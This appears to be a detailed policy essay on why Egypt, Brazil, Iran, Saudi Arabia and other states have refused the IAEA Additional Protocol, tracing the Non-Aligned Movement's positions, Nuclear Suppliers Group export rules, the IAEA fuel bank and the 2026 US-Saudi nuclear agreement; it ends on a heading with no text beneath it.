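Egypt's deputy foreign minister, Ramzy Ezzeldin Ramzy, made the country's bluntest statement on the protocol in a speech he delivered for Aboul Gheit, probably in December 2007. The Jerusalem Post's *Egypt won't sign UN nuclear watchdog protocols* places the speech a month after Saudi Arabia proposed a regional enrichment plant, and Reuters places it after Egypt announced in late October that it would build nuclear power stations.

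Ramzy said Egypt would not sign because the protocol was voluntary and because it would accept no further commitment while Israel stayed outside the NPT. He also objected to suppliers who wanted to make the protocol a condition for selling nuclear technology, and he defended the right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. His reported remarks did not mention the nuclear powers' arsenals.

Egypt made a more general argument in August 2023, at a preparatory meeting for the 2026 conference. Hiroshima for Global Peace quotes it as rejecting any obligations "that go beyond Article III" and describing attempts to tie the protocol to the treaty as a breach of the treaty's "delicate balance". Brazil said much the same at that meeting. In the 2026 conference's committee on inspections and regional questions, Egypt's Permanent Mission to the United Nations (2026) fully supported the Non-Aligned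 Movement's statement.

Fahmy's recollections suggest that the regional complaint matters more to Egypt than the one about disarmament. He said that Egypt wanted the nuclear powers to do much more about disarmament, but that in 1995 its immediate concerns were regional. In May 2026, speaking for himself, he told Nosenko (2026, *The Middle East and the NPT*) that the five nuclear-weapon states were "delinquent". He accused the treaty's depositaries, the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, of neglecting both the Middle East zone and arms control among themselves. An Egyptian diplomat can easily treat the two complaints as one, because these three states are responsible for both promises.

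### Other possible motives

Critics doubt that Egypt acts only on principle. Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, argued in 2010 that Egypt's campaign against Israel's arsenal was misdirection. The threat from Israel had not changed since the two countries made peace in 1979, he wrote, whereas Iraq, Iran and Syria had all since tried to acquire the means to make nuclear weapons. This may explain why Egypt pressed the issue harder at particular moments, but it does not explain the demand itself, which Egypt made in 1968 and followed in 1974 with a proposal, backed by Iran, for a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone.

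Egypt may also want to keep open the option of nuclear weapons. Misher reports that some critics think deadlock suits Cairo, because it can keep saying that the NPT has not made it safer and so retain a justification for leaving. When an American interviewer asked Aboul Gheit in April 2010 whether Egypt might need its own nuclear weapons, he answered, "We will not announce ourselves on that possibility now." Fahmy said that the armed forces left arms control to the diplomats as long as they did not compromise on Egypt's "potential capacity". These remarks show that officials saw some value in an option they had not used. They are not evidence of a weapons programme, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor records that Egypt neither produces nor stocks material for weapons.

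Regional leadership is another plausible motive. The campaign against Israel's arsenal gives Egypt a cause on which Arab governments agree, and Misher notes that better relations with Israel could weaken Egypt's standing among them. But few of those governments have sacrificed much to follow Egypt. The Arab League abandoned a common position in 1995, no other government joined Egypt's walkout in 2013, and the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in return for nuclear cooperation with the United States. The Emirates now consider the protocol an integral part of IAEA inspections.

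Egypt has a more awkward reason to be wary of the protocol because its existing declarations were incomplete. In February 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, some fuel rods, and experiments in which scientists irradiated uranium and thorium and then dissolved them. According to Dawn, Egypt blamed a lack of clarity about its duties, especially for small quantities used in research. More undeclared material turned up later, and in 2007 and 2008 inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium at Inshas, a nuclear research site. Egypt thought the particles might have arrived on contaminated transport containers.

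Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt*, found no reason to conclude that Egypt had deliberately evaded its obligations. He had run the IAEA's inspections department, and he mostly criticized the agency for reporting its findings slowly and incompletely. But he also noted Egypt's 2004 admission that its atomic energy authority lacked the power to control all nuclear material in the country. Such an authority would struggle to produce the much wider declaration that the protocol requires. South Korea had admitted to undeclared work of its own the same year, while preparing to adopt the protocol, so Egyptian officials could see what the process might reveal.

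Bargaining over Israel fits Egypt's refusals better than embarrassment over old laboratory work does. Egypt has attached the same condition about Israel to several treaties since 1992. Embarrassment could explain why it avoids the protocol, but not why it also avoids treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests. The policy has not changed Israel's position. It has probably lasted because it also keeps Egypt's options open and has done the country fairly little harm.

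### What refusal has cost

Egypt has been able to buy power reactors without the protocol. When Ramzy spoke, it already had offers of nuclear cooperation from China, Russia and Kazakhstan, according to Reuters, and experts suggested that the United States might help if Egypt signed the protocol and gave up enrichment. Egypt chose Russia, which is building four reactors at El Dabaa, on the Mediterranean coast. Russia supports wider adoption of the protocol but opposes making it compulsory, so it probably did not insist that Egypt accept it. By refusing, Egypt has kept its legal freedom to enrich, though it may have lost a competing American offer and some bargaining power over price and terms.

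Egypt has also not received the IAEA's broader conclusion. Goldschmidt thought applying the protocol, even without signing it, would be the best way for Egypt to resolve the issue of its undeclared material.

Egypt's credibility suffers most over the test ban, which cannot enter into force until Egypt and several other named states ratify it. The New Agenda Coalition itself put the test ban among the disarmament steps the parties accepted in 2000. When Egypt demands that the nuclear powers carry out what they agreed that year, they can reply that Egypt has not done so either.

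## Do non-aligned states withhold as a group?

Some of the governments that refuse the Additional Protocol claim to speak for developing countries. Hibbs (2012), in *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol*, describes how a few of them, joined by others such as Cuba and Venezuela, presented refusal as a position of the Non-Aligned Movement. They said they would not open their own programmes to further inspection until the nuclear powers disarmed and rich countries shared nuclear technology. Yet by the time Hibbs wrote, 75 members of the Movement had concluded a protocol, including Cuba, whose protocol took effect in 2004.

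Brazil, the most persistent objector, is not even a member. It has observer status, and Argentina left the Movement in 1991.

### What the Movement asks for

The non-aligned states that belong to the NPT submitted several joint papers in April 2025, in preparation for the 2026 review conference. Of these, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Safeguards* (2025) bears most directly on the protocol. In it, they urge every state without a comprehensive safeguards agreement to conclude one. They also ask for a "clear distinction between legal obligations and voluntary confidence-building measures", and insist that nobody turn voluntary measures into legal duties. They say that any additional measures must leave intact the rights of non-nuclear states, which have already renounced nuclear weapons, and that efforts against proliferation "must be parallel to simultaneous efforts aiming at nuclear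 disarmament".

In the paper, the Movement never names the Additional Protocol or asks any member to refuse one. Its language on disarmament is also much softer than Brazil's 2008 condition, since it wants the two efforts to proceed together but does not say what follows if they don't. A government with a protocol in force can endorse all of this without contradicting itself.

In a companion paper, *Verification* (2025), the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties calls for more inspection of other countries. It wants the nuclear-weapon states to place all their nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, partly to provide baseline data for measuring disarmament. It also proposes a standing committee to monitor cuts in arsenals. This is a more practical demand than "disarm first", because a nuclear power could meet part of it without giving up any warheads.

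The joint position is weakest in its claim that existing safeguards already provide "credible assurances" and that suppliers therefore have no reason to restrict trade with any state that accepts them. Hibbs lists five countries that the IAEA found, after 1997, had failed to declare nuclear activities under those safeguards: Egypt, Iran, Libya, South Korea and Syria. All but South Korea belong to the Movement. The IAEA had suspected undeclared work in South Korea since the 1990s and had asked informally to see the laser equipment involved, but the government refused. South Korea began applying the protocol in February 2004, and six months later the agency reported that the country had failed to declare plutonium separation and uranium enrichment.

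### How a few states can set the line

The Movement adopts its positions by consensus, and its diplomats negotiate them largely out of public view. The main study of this process is Potter and Mukhatzhanova's *The Nuclear Politics of the Non-Aligned Movement*. Its subtitle, *Principles versus Pragmatism*, refers to the tension between the common line and individual members' interests.

When a group decides by consensus, the members who care most about a text tend to have the most influence over it. A member with an enrichment plant has good reason to read every draft, while one with no reactors gains little from a fight over one paragraph on inspections and may want help from the same colleagues on aid or trade. Keeping an old sentence is also easier than agreeing on a new one. The two papers of 2025 look like texts carried over from earlier years. The IAEA's General Conference meets every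 year, but the agency resolutions that the papers cite on confidentiality and inspection planning date from 2016 to 2018.

This may exaggerate the role of the few. Many members that accepted the protocol seem to believe that it should remain voluntary. South Africa has had one since 2002, but it still objected when the Nuclear Suppliers Group drafted rules making the protocol a condition of sensitive exports. A government can think a commitment wise and still dislike having other countries impose it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Collisions* identifies two obstacles to reform of the NPT system: a handful of key states that oppose particular steps, and large groups such as the Movement that dispute much of the agenda. The protocol has met both, since a handful of states refuse to sign it and many more refuse to make it compulsory.

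### The wording at review conferences

That larger group has its greatest effect at review conferences. In 2000 the Netherlands and Sweden proposed making the protocol a requirement for NPT parties, and other states told them this was premature, according to Hibbs. Many still objected in 2010. The parties settled on wording from a 2009 IAEA resolution, which said that the measures in the safeguards agreement and the protocol together represent "the enhanced verification standard". They encouraged states without a protocol to conclude one "as soon as possible" and asked the IAEA to help. They also recorded that each state decides for itself whether to conclude one.

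The word "enhanced" helps the holdouts because it implies that the protocol goes beyond the ordinary standard, so a state without one still meets its obligations. Supporters of the protocol would like to remove that implication. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's Board in June, describes the two agreements together as "the current verification standard under the NPT". If the treaty's parties adopted that phrase, Brazil and Egypt would fall below the standard even though their conduct had not changed.

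They have not come close to adopting it. The parties have not agreed on any wording since 2010, because every review conference after that has ended without a final document. In 2022, Russia blocked the draft over passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, not over the protocol. So the Movement has not had to defend its position in an adopted text for sixteen years.

### How many have accepted

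Adoption has continued in the meantime. In 2012, by Hibbs's count, 115 states had an additional protocol in force. At the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement, and four had neither. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had raised the number with both to 138 by June 2025, the date of the latest full count in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia brought both agreements into force in 2026, raising the number to 140 and leaving about 46 states with only the safeguards agreement.

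Most of the Movement's own members have done the same. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that about 80 of the 120 had a protocol in force at the end of 2024. (Hibbs's count of 75 included some that had signed but not yet ratified.) Vietnam brought one into force in 2012, Thailand in 2017, Zimbabwe in 2021 and Bolivia in 2023, all without waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm.

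The lack of a protocol also doesn't prove that a government is withholding. Most of the states without one have few or no nuclear activities, and when the IAEA began approaching such countries in 2010, it found that some had no objection but knew little about the subject. Others signed protocols long ago that have not entered into force, including Malaysia and Tunisia, which both signed in 2005. We would need to search each country's parliamentary record to tell how much of this delay is due to policy and how much to a crowded legislative agenda, but neither government is known for campaigning against the protocol as Brazil and Egypt have.

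### The remaining holdouts

A holdout, for this purpose, is a state with significant nuclear activity and no protocol in force. In 2012 Hibbs named Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Syria and Venezuela. An older list from NTI, a research and advocacy group in Washington, also included Algeria and North Korea. Leaving North Korea aside, the list in late 2026 looks like this:

| State | Nuclear activity | Additional Protocol |
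|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Research reactors | Signed in 2018, not in force |
| Argentina | Power reactors and nuclear exports | Not signed |
| Brazil | Enrichment, power reactors, submarine programme | Not signed |
| Egypt | Research reactors, four power reactors under construction | Not signed |
| Iran | Enrichment programme | Signed in 2003, never in force, not applied since 2021 |
| Saudi Arabia | Research reactor built but not fuelled, power reactors planned | Not signed |
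| Syria | 73 tonnes of natural uranium, remains of an undeclared reactor | Not signed |

Venezuela had not signed a protocol by the end of 2024, but it no longer belongs on the list because it now has very little for inspectors to see. In May 2026 the United States announced that it had removed the country's last enriched uranium, 13.5 kilograms in spent fuel from a research reactor, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026).

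Syria has changed more than any other country in the table. In 2011 the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance for secretly building a reactor at Deir Ezzor, which Israel had bombed in 2007. In 2012 Hibbs suggested that a new Syrian government might drop the old one's opposition to the protocol. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's has moved some way in that direction. *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (Fares, 2026) reports that the new government told the IAEA in July 2026 about nuclear material at an undeclared site, and let the agency's head visit Deir Ezzor in August. On 9 September the Board agreed by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. Al-Monitor's *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026) names Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia as the resolution's sponsors. Two of the four have protocols.

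Syria has returned to compliance with its existing agreement, but it is unclear whether it will also bring a protocol into force. European governments urged it to do so without delay in the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026). Five days after the Board's decision, the Syrian foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, called for inspections at all facilities in the region "without exception", citing the 1995 resolution on the Middle East. Egypt makes the same argument, and Syria may continue to make it despite the change of government in Damascus.

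Saudi Arabia has become a holdout because its nuclear plans have grown. For years it had reduced safeguards meant for countries with almost no nuclear material. It gave those up in 2024 and accepted full inspections, but not the protocol. The United States had long required the protocol for nuclear cooperation, and the talks stalled over it for more than a decade. The Trump administration then dropped the demand, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), and the two governments completed the agreement in July 2026. It went to Congress in August for a 90-day review.

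In place of the protocol, the Saudis accepted a bilateral arrangement under which the IAEA may inspect at short notice, but only at sites where the two countries work together, so it could not inspect a secret workshop elsewhere. The deal also opens a path to Saudi enrichment. Saudi leaders' best-known statements on the subject are about Iran. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". If the Saudi government thinks in those terms, it would have reasons to avoid wider inspections even if the United States and Russia disarmed.

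### Members that accepted without waiting

Indonesia signed a protocol on 29 September 1999 and brought it into force the same day, before Japan did and more than nine years before the United States did. South Africa likewise signed a protocol and brought it into force on a single day in September 2002. Both countries support the Movement's demands on disarmament, and South Africa, through the New Agenda Coalition, has signed many of the same complaints about Article VI as Brazil and Egypt.

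*Mixed Success in Promoting a New Safeguards Agreement* (Gibbons 2022) compares how Indonesia, Japan and Egypt responded when the United States campaigned for every country to adopt the protocol. Indonesia and Egypt were both large non-aligned states that wanted disarmament, but Indonesia adopted the protocol and Egypt refused. Indonesia had little to lose by adopting it, since it had no enrichment industry to shield and no neighbour in Israel's position. South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991, and probably had more to gain than most from letting inspectors confirm that nothing remained. John Carlson, formerly Australia's safeguards chief, told Hibbs that states adopt the protocol to be sure of their neighbours and to reassure them in return. Neither motive depends on American or Russian disarmament.

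By accepting new obligations, Indonesia and South Africa gave up the chance to trade their acceptance for disarmament, and nothing suggests that their example made the nuclear powers disarm any faster. But unlike Egypt and Brazil, they can press the complaint about Article VI without anyone asking what they are hiding.

Chile, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates went further at the 2010 review conference, where, according to Hibbs, they broke with the Movement over the protocol. Chile's protocol had been in force since 2003 and Singapore's since 2008. The Emirates had signed theirs a year before the conference and brought it into force seven months after it. A rule making the protocol compulsory would have imposed nothing on these three governments that they had not already accepted, but it would have bound others, including larger neighbours of the Emirates that had nuclear ambitions.

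Three dissenters did not split the Movement, and the joint papers of 2025 do not reflect their view. Members that disagree with the common position can also work outside it. In March 2026 four members, Chile, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, joined Australia, Germany, Japan and others in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026).

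### Iran

Iran, which took over the Movement's chairmanship in mid-2012, uses the same language of balanced rights and obligations as the other holdouts. It is a harder case than Brazil or Egypt because the IAEA has found that it breached duties it had already accepted.

Iran has applied the protocol twice and stopped both times. It signed in December 2003, after the IAEA cited it for eighteen years of undeclared nuclear work, and suspended application about two years later. It applied the protocol again from January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which other governments promised relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, although Iran was complying, and Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021.

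The second suspension is easier to defend as fair than most appeals to Article VI. Iran had accepted wider inspections in return for specific benefits due on known dates, and the most important of the other parties withdrew those benefits. The commitment Iran suspended was also only provisional.

But no such defence covers Iran's conduct under its comprehensive safeguards agreement. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because of "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. The Board has since recalled that finding in another text on Iran (IAEA, 2026). The agency stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026, the IAEA (2026) told its Board in June. A joint statement that June, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), acknowledged safety concerns but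 argued that Iran can admit inspectors when it sees an advantage. It also complained that Iran ignores Security Council and Board resolutions calling on it to implement the protocol immediately.

Iran's record weakens the Movement's claim that the older safeguards are enough, because the undeclared locations were the kind of place that the protocol lets inspectors ask to visit. The complaint about disarmament could still be true, since whether the nuclear powers have negotiated in good faith does not depend on who raises the matter.

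It also creates a problem for the other holdouts. In its paper on safeguards, the Movement does not distinguish a state that refuses new inspections from one that obstructs inspections it has already accepted. It warns instead against "politically motivated attempts" to hamper peaceful nuclear programmes, a phrase that either kind of state can use, and Iran could block any sharper wording under the consensus rule. Brazil and Egypt therefore have to show the difference themselves, by admitting inspectors wherever their existing agreements require it. Brazil has done this more convincingly than Egypt, because Egypt has made incomplete declarations.

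## How did these states resist tighter export and fuel rules?

A government that dislikes the Additional Protocol can refuse to sign it, but it can't stop suppliers from making the protocol a condition of buying their nuclear equipment. A government that controls exports of AI chips can likewise decide who receives them. Importers can object under Article IV of the NPT when suppliers add conditions, but the article doesn't oblige any country to make a particular sale.

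An importer that rejects a condition can go without, develop the technology itself or find a less demanding seller. It can also try to change the rule before suppliers adopt it, which is easiest from inside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Exporters set up the group after India's 1974 nuclear test. India had made the plutonium in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water (Arms Control Association, *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?*, 2026). The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each member may add its own conditions. Brazil has been a member since 1996, but Egypt has never joined.

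### Bush's 2004 proposals

On 11 February 2004, President George W. Bush said that the NPT had a "loophole" that let countries seek nuclear weapons under cover of civilian programmes. He said the suppliers should refuse to sell technology for enrichment or reprocessing (separating plutonium from spent fuel) to any state without "full scale, functioning" plants of its own (Bush 2004, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). He also wanted them to sell civilian nuclear equipment only to countries that had signed the Additional Protocol. In return, according to a White House fact sheet (American Presidency Project), states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing would have reliable access to reactor fuel at a reasonable cost.

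The first of these proposals would have frozen the list of countries that could buy the technology. It would probably have excluded Brazil, because Brazil's Resende plant did not begin commercial operation until 2006. The Arms Control Association reported that a Brazilian diplomat called the idea "unacceptable to Brazil, precisely because we see ourselves as so strictly committed" to nonproliferation and disarmament.

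This was a fair objection. Bush's test depended on what a country had already built rather than how it had behaved, much as the NPT had sorted countries by its cut-off date of 1 January 1967. American officials had no serious complaint about Brazil's conduct. Roger Noriega, an assistant secretary of state, said his government had "a terrific amount of confidence in Brazil", but the proposed rule made no allowance for that. Bush was also asking importers to sign the protocol, which the United States itself did not bring into force until 2009.

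Canada, a large uranium exporter, objected as well as developing countries, since it wanted to keep open the option of enriching its own uranium. The Group of Eight industrial powers agreed to a one-year pause on new transfers in 2004 and renewed it annually for several years, but the suppliers never adopted the ban Bush proposed. Instead, they began negotiating criteria for buyers, so that a country with a good record would have a way to qualify. One proposed criterion was the Additional Protocol.

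### Why a fuel reserve looked like a threat

In September 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian diplomat who then headed the IAEA, asked a group of experts how the agency could help guarantee countries a supply of fuel. In February 2005 they recommended that it consider running a fuel bank, he recalled in a 2009 speech published by the Acronym Institute. The bank would hold low-enriched uranium for countries whose normal supplier had cut them off. A country that could count on this reserve would have less reason to build its own enrichment plant.

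The Board of Governors eventually considered two main proposals. Russia offered to keep 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) offered $50 million in 2006 towards a reserve that the IAEA would own, if governments contributed another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Norway met that target by March 2009. The money would buy 60 to 80 tonnes, roughly enough for the core of one typical power reactor.

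The Russian fuel reserve offered a modest benefit. According to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, a country drawing on it would pay the market price in advance. Russia would ship the uranium to St Petersburg, where ownership would pass to the IAEA and immediately on to the customer. A country could use the reserve only if its supply had failed for a reason other than its own breach of nonproliferation commitments. The reserve insured against a political cut-off, which mattered most to countries just starting to build reactors and least to those already planning to enrich uranium themselves.

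Neither proposal won approval in June 2009. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that negotiates jointly with China in UN bodies, urged caution and respect for "the principle of non-discrimination" (G77 (2009)). In November Russia asked for a vote, although the Board normally decides by consensus. Twenty-three members voted in favour and three abstained. The eight votes against came from Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela. A diplomat told Horner that the countries withholding support feared the arrangement could "erode their Article 4 rights".

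The resolution's text gave little basis for this fear. It stated that the Russian reserve would not affect those rights. A recipient only had to be under full inspections through its existing agreement, have a finding that it had diverted no declared material, and have no safeguards issue pending before the Board. It did not have to accept the Additional Protocol, so Brazil could have bought fuel from the reserve without changing any of its policies.

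But the opponents had understood that rich countries supported the idea in order to persuade others not to enrich. Some early versions had required recipients to give up enrichment, and Bush had offered fuel on that condition in 2004. The purpose stayed the same after the requirement was dropped. Sam Nunn, NTI's co-chairman, said that the fuel bank gave countries an "alternative" to enriching. If supply were assured, suppliers could more easily argue that a new enrichment plant had no commercial purpose and must therefore be suspicious. A voluntary benefit could then become a reason to refuse technology later, without anyone amending Article IV.

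Some members even objected to others calling enrichment and reprocessing "sensitive", because they thought the label would justify restrictions. The IAEA's staff replied that the Board had long classified both as sensitive when it granted technical help. Corey Hinderstein, an NTI vice president, thought such debates had lost touch with reality, since a later government could misuse a plant built for peaceful purposes. This is a good reason to worry about enrichment plants, but it applies equally to countries that already have them, and the objectors thought it discriminatory to restrict only the countries that don't.

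The IAEA Board approved NTI's fuel bank proposal on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. The proposal's supporters had spent months explaining it, and the plan now stated that having the right to fuel from the bank "shall not require giving up the right" to develop a country's own fuel cycle. In *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, Horner reports that a State Department official attributed the document's tone to those months of discussion.

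The wording reduced opposition more than it added support. None of the eight countries that had opposed the Russian plan voted for this one. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board. India and Kenya moved from abstention to support, although India could not use the bank because it does not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. A European diplomat also credited the Board's more "favorable composition" for the result. Kazakhstan, the only country that had expressed interest in hosting the bank, received the bank's uranium in 2019.

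By resisting, the objectors obtained a written assurance that they could accept a benefit without giving up a right. They could not stop the bank, because the Board could create it by majority vote. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, one determined member could block a decision.

### The exemption for India

Since 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines had barred members from selling reactors or fuel to countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, with an exception for the five nuclear-weapon states. India, which never joined the NPT, could not meet that condition while keeping its weapons programme. In 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would open civilian nuclear trade, and on 6 September 2008 the group exempted India from the condition.

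In return, India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put the civilian plants under inspection, conclude an additional protocol and continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. Supporters could say that inspectors would see more of India's nuclear industry than before. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons, and that India had received the main commercial benefit of NPT membership without giving up its nuclear weapons. A country outside the NPT does not have to adopt the whole model additional protocol, and the Arms Control Association (2026) notes that critics regard India's version as weak.

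The exemption also undid a condition that the non-nuclear states had obtained in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. The parties had agreed that new supply arrangements should require full inspections and a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons, but India offered neither. Governments that had accepted both could reasonably ask why they should also accept the Additional Protocol when the suppliers had just relaxed the older standard for a country with a nuclear arsenal.

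Brazil was well placed to raise this objection and could have blocked the decision, which required consensus, but it let the exemption pass. Ireland and New Zealand, two of Brazil's partners in the New Agenda Coalition, held out with Austria for tighter terms before they gave way. Brazil may have valued its growing ties with India, or welcomed a sign that the suppliers would bend their rules for a large developing country. Either motive would be understandable, but Brazil's consent fits poorly with its complaint that nuclear rules discriminate, because the suppliers had made an exception for a nuclear-armed country on the basis of its importance.

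Three months later, Brazil published its condition about disarmament. By then the suppliers had also drafted an exception for Brazil.

### Brazil's exception in the 2011 rule

The suppliers had considered requiring the Additional Protocol for all nuclear trade, as Bush had proposed, but they narrowed the proposal to enrichment and reprocessing. According to Hibbs, officials from the objecting countries warned that governments forced to sign the protocol would resent it and fail to apply it, which would damage its credibility. Hibbs rejects this argument because a protocol in force is as binding as a safeguards agreement, and the IAEA can report breaches of either to its Board. He is right about the law, but reluctant governments can still answer slowly and dispute every request for access.

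Argentina, Brazil and South Africa objected even to the narrower rule from the outset. A November 2008 draft therefore gave buyers a choice between an additional protocol and a regional arrangement, approved by the IAEA, that "operates to achieve the same objective" of giving confidence in peaceful use. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) pointed out that only two such arrangements existed. One was Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, whose members already had protocols. The other was ABACC, through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other, so the alternative helped only those two countries.

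Turkey's objections blocked agreement at the group's meeting in June 2010, the Carnegie Endowment (2010) reported. The members adopted a rule in June 2011, after more than six years of negotiation. Under this rule, suppliers should authorise exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology only if the buyer has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. "Pending this", the buyer may instead be applying "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", including a regional system for accounting and control that the IAEA's Board has approved.

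Brazil's foreign ministry announced that the suppliers had recognised the Quadripartite Agreement as "an alternative criterion to the Additional Protocol", and it expected Brazil's nuclear programme to gain greater access to technology, according to ABACC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) recognizes the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative criterion* (2011). The ministry's description somewhat overstates the result. The final text dropped the draft's phrase about achieving the same objective, and the words "pending this" imply that the protocol is still the eventual goal. But the suppliers set no deadline for Brazil to adopt it. Brazil also didn't have to do anything new, because the Quadripartite Agreement had been its comprehensive safeguards agreement for two decades.

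Specialists disagreed about whether the exception was justified. According to an article published by the Arms Control Association, the ABACC system and the protocol serve different purposes, but both give more confidence than a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, and both meet the new rule's nonproliferation requirements. This is plausible for equipment in a plant that inspectors already visit. It is less convincing for the suppliers' main worry, that a buyer might copy imported technology in a secret plant, because ABACC has no special powers to look for such plants.

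The other worry was that more states would imitate ABACC. On the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011), the nonproliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis asked what would stop Algeria and Libya from copying its text and changing the names. He wanted the suppliers to approve any new regional arrangement. According to Pretorius (2013), Lewis also noted that a draft would have recognised only arrangements concluded before a certain year. The adopted sentence has no cut-off year but requires approval by the IAEA's Board.

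Brazil won this exception because it could veto the tighter rules that the United States had spent years seeking. For the other members, adding a clause for Brazil and Argentina was an easy way to reach agreement. Nobody had to persuade Brazil that the protocol was fair or show it progress on disarmament.

Egypt had no seat in the group and belonged to no regional inspection system, so the same rule shut it out of enrichment technology. It could complain in Vienna and New York, but the suppliers did not need its agreement. The practical difference between Egypt and Brazil was smaller than this suggests, since the guidelines discourage all such transfers and Brazil already had its own centrifuges. Brazil mainly avoided a rule that would have classed it as unfit to buy the technology.

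### What suppliers require now

The 2011 rule still applies only to enrichment and reprocessing. For reactors and fuel, the guidelines require a comprehensive safeguards agreement but not the protocol, and each exporter decides whether to ask for more. In 2012 Hibbs found that only Australia explicitly required the protocol for any trade in nuclear equipment and materials, while the United States and some other advanced countries required it in practice for new agreements. Russia has supplied Egypt's reactors without the protocol.

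American law does not require a country to have a protocol before it signs a nuclear cooperation agreement, but since the defence authorisation act for 2020, a president who wants an agreement with a country that lacks one must first send Congress a report justifying the decision. Earlier administrations had occasionally made agreements without requiring a protocol. The agreements with Argentina and Brazil date from shortly after the IAEA approved the model protocol, and India had no protocol while it was negotiating its agreement. In 2024 the United States brought agreements into force with the Philippines and Singapore, which both already had protocols.

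The July 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia broke with this practice. In 2020 President Trump told the IAEA's General Conference that every country should adopt the protocol, but his administration has now dropped that demand for Saudi Arabia, which wants to enrich uranium. The two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment there makes commercial sense. If the study favours it, the United States might build and run the plant to keep Saudi Arabia from acquiring the technology. If not, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026).

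The IAEA would carry out the bilateral safeguards agreement that replaces the protocol, and the IAEA's Board must approve the agreement. For sites where the two countries work together, the agreement borrows much from the protocol, including a ten-year plan for the fuel cycle and visits at 24 hours' notice. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) lists what the agreement leaves out, including uranium mines, wide-area environmental sampling and centrifuge workshops that hold no nuclear material. The workshops are the most serious omission, because a country preparing a secret enrichment plant would need one.

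In *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, Nephew (2026) judges the text that went to Congress more favourably than some other specialists do.

If the United States transferred enrichment technology on these terms, it would probably depart from the rule it championed in 2011. The administration's published assessment does not address this problem. American lawyers could argue that the bilateral agreement is one of the "appropriate safeguards agreements" accepted, until a protocol is in force, under the clause that Brazil secured. That argument looks weak, because the clause also calls for a regional accounting system, which Saudi Arabia lacks. Still, the transfer would widen Brazil's exception in the way that critics feared in 2011, and a supplier would be responsible. The Arms Control Association expects other exporters to make similar exceptions for their own partners,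 and thinks Iran will not accept the protocol if Saudi Arabia does not have to.

Saudi Arabia obtained these terms without being a member of the suppliers' group. It could keep refusing the protocol because it had other possible sellers. It has sought bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, and the Trump administration wanted American firms to win the business. Suppliers find it hard to maintain a condition when the buyer is rich and a competitor does not insist on it.

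The agreement may still fail. Trump has said that it depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, through which several Arab countries recognised Israel, although its text contains no such condition. On 1 December 2026, Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey expected the Senate to vote within days on their resolution to block the agreement (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). Two days later, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) said that the agreement would probably still take effect later that month, but that the new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, could make it difficult to carry out.

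## Is unfinished disarmament the real reason for refusing?

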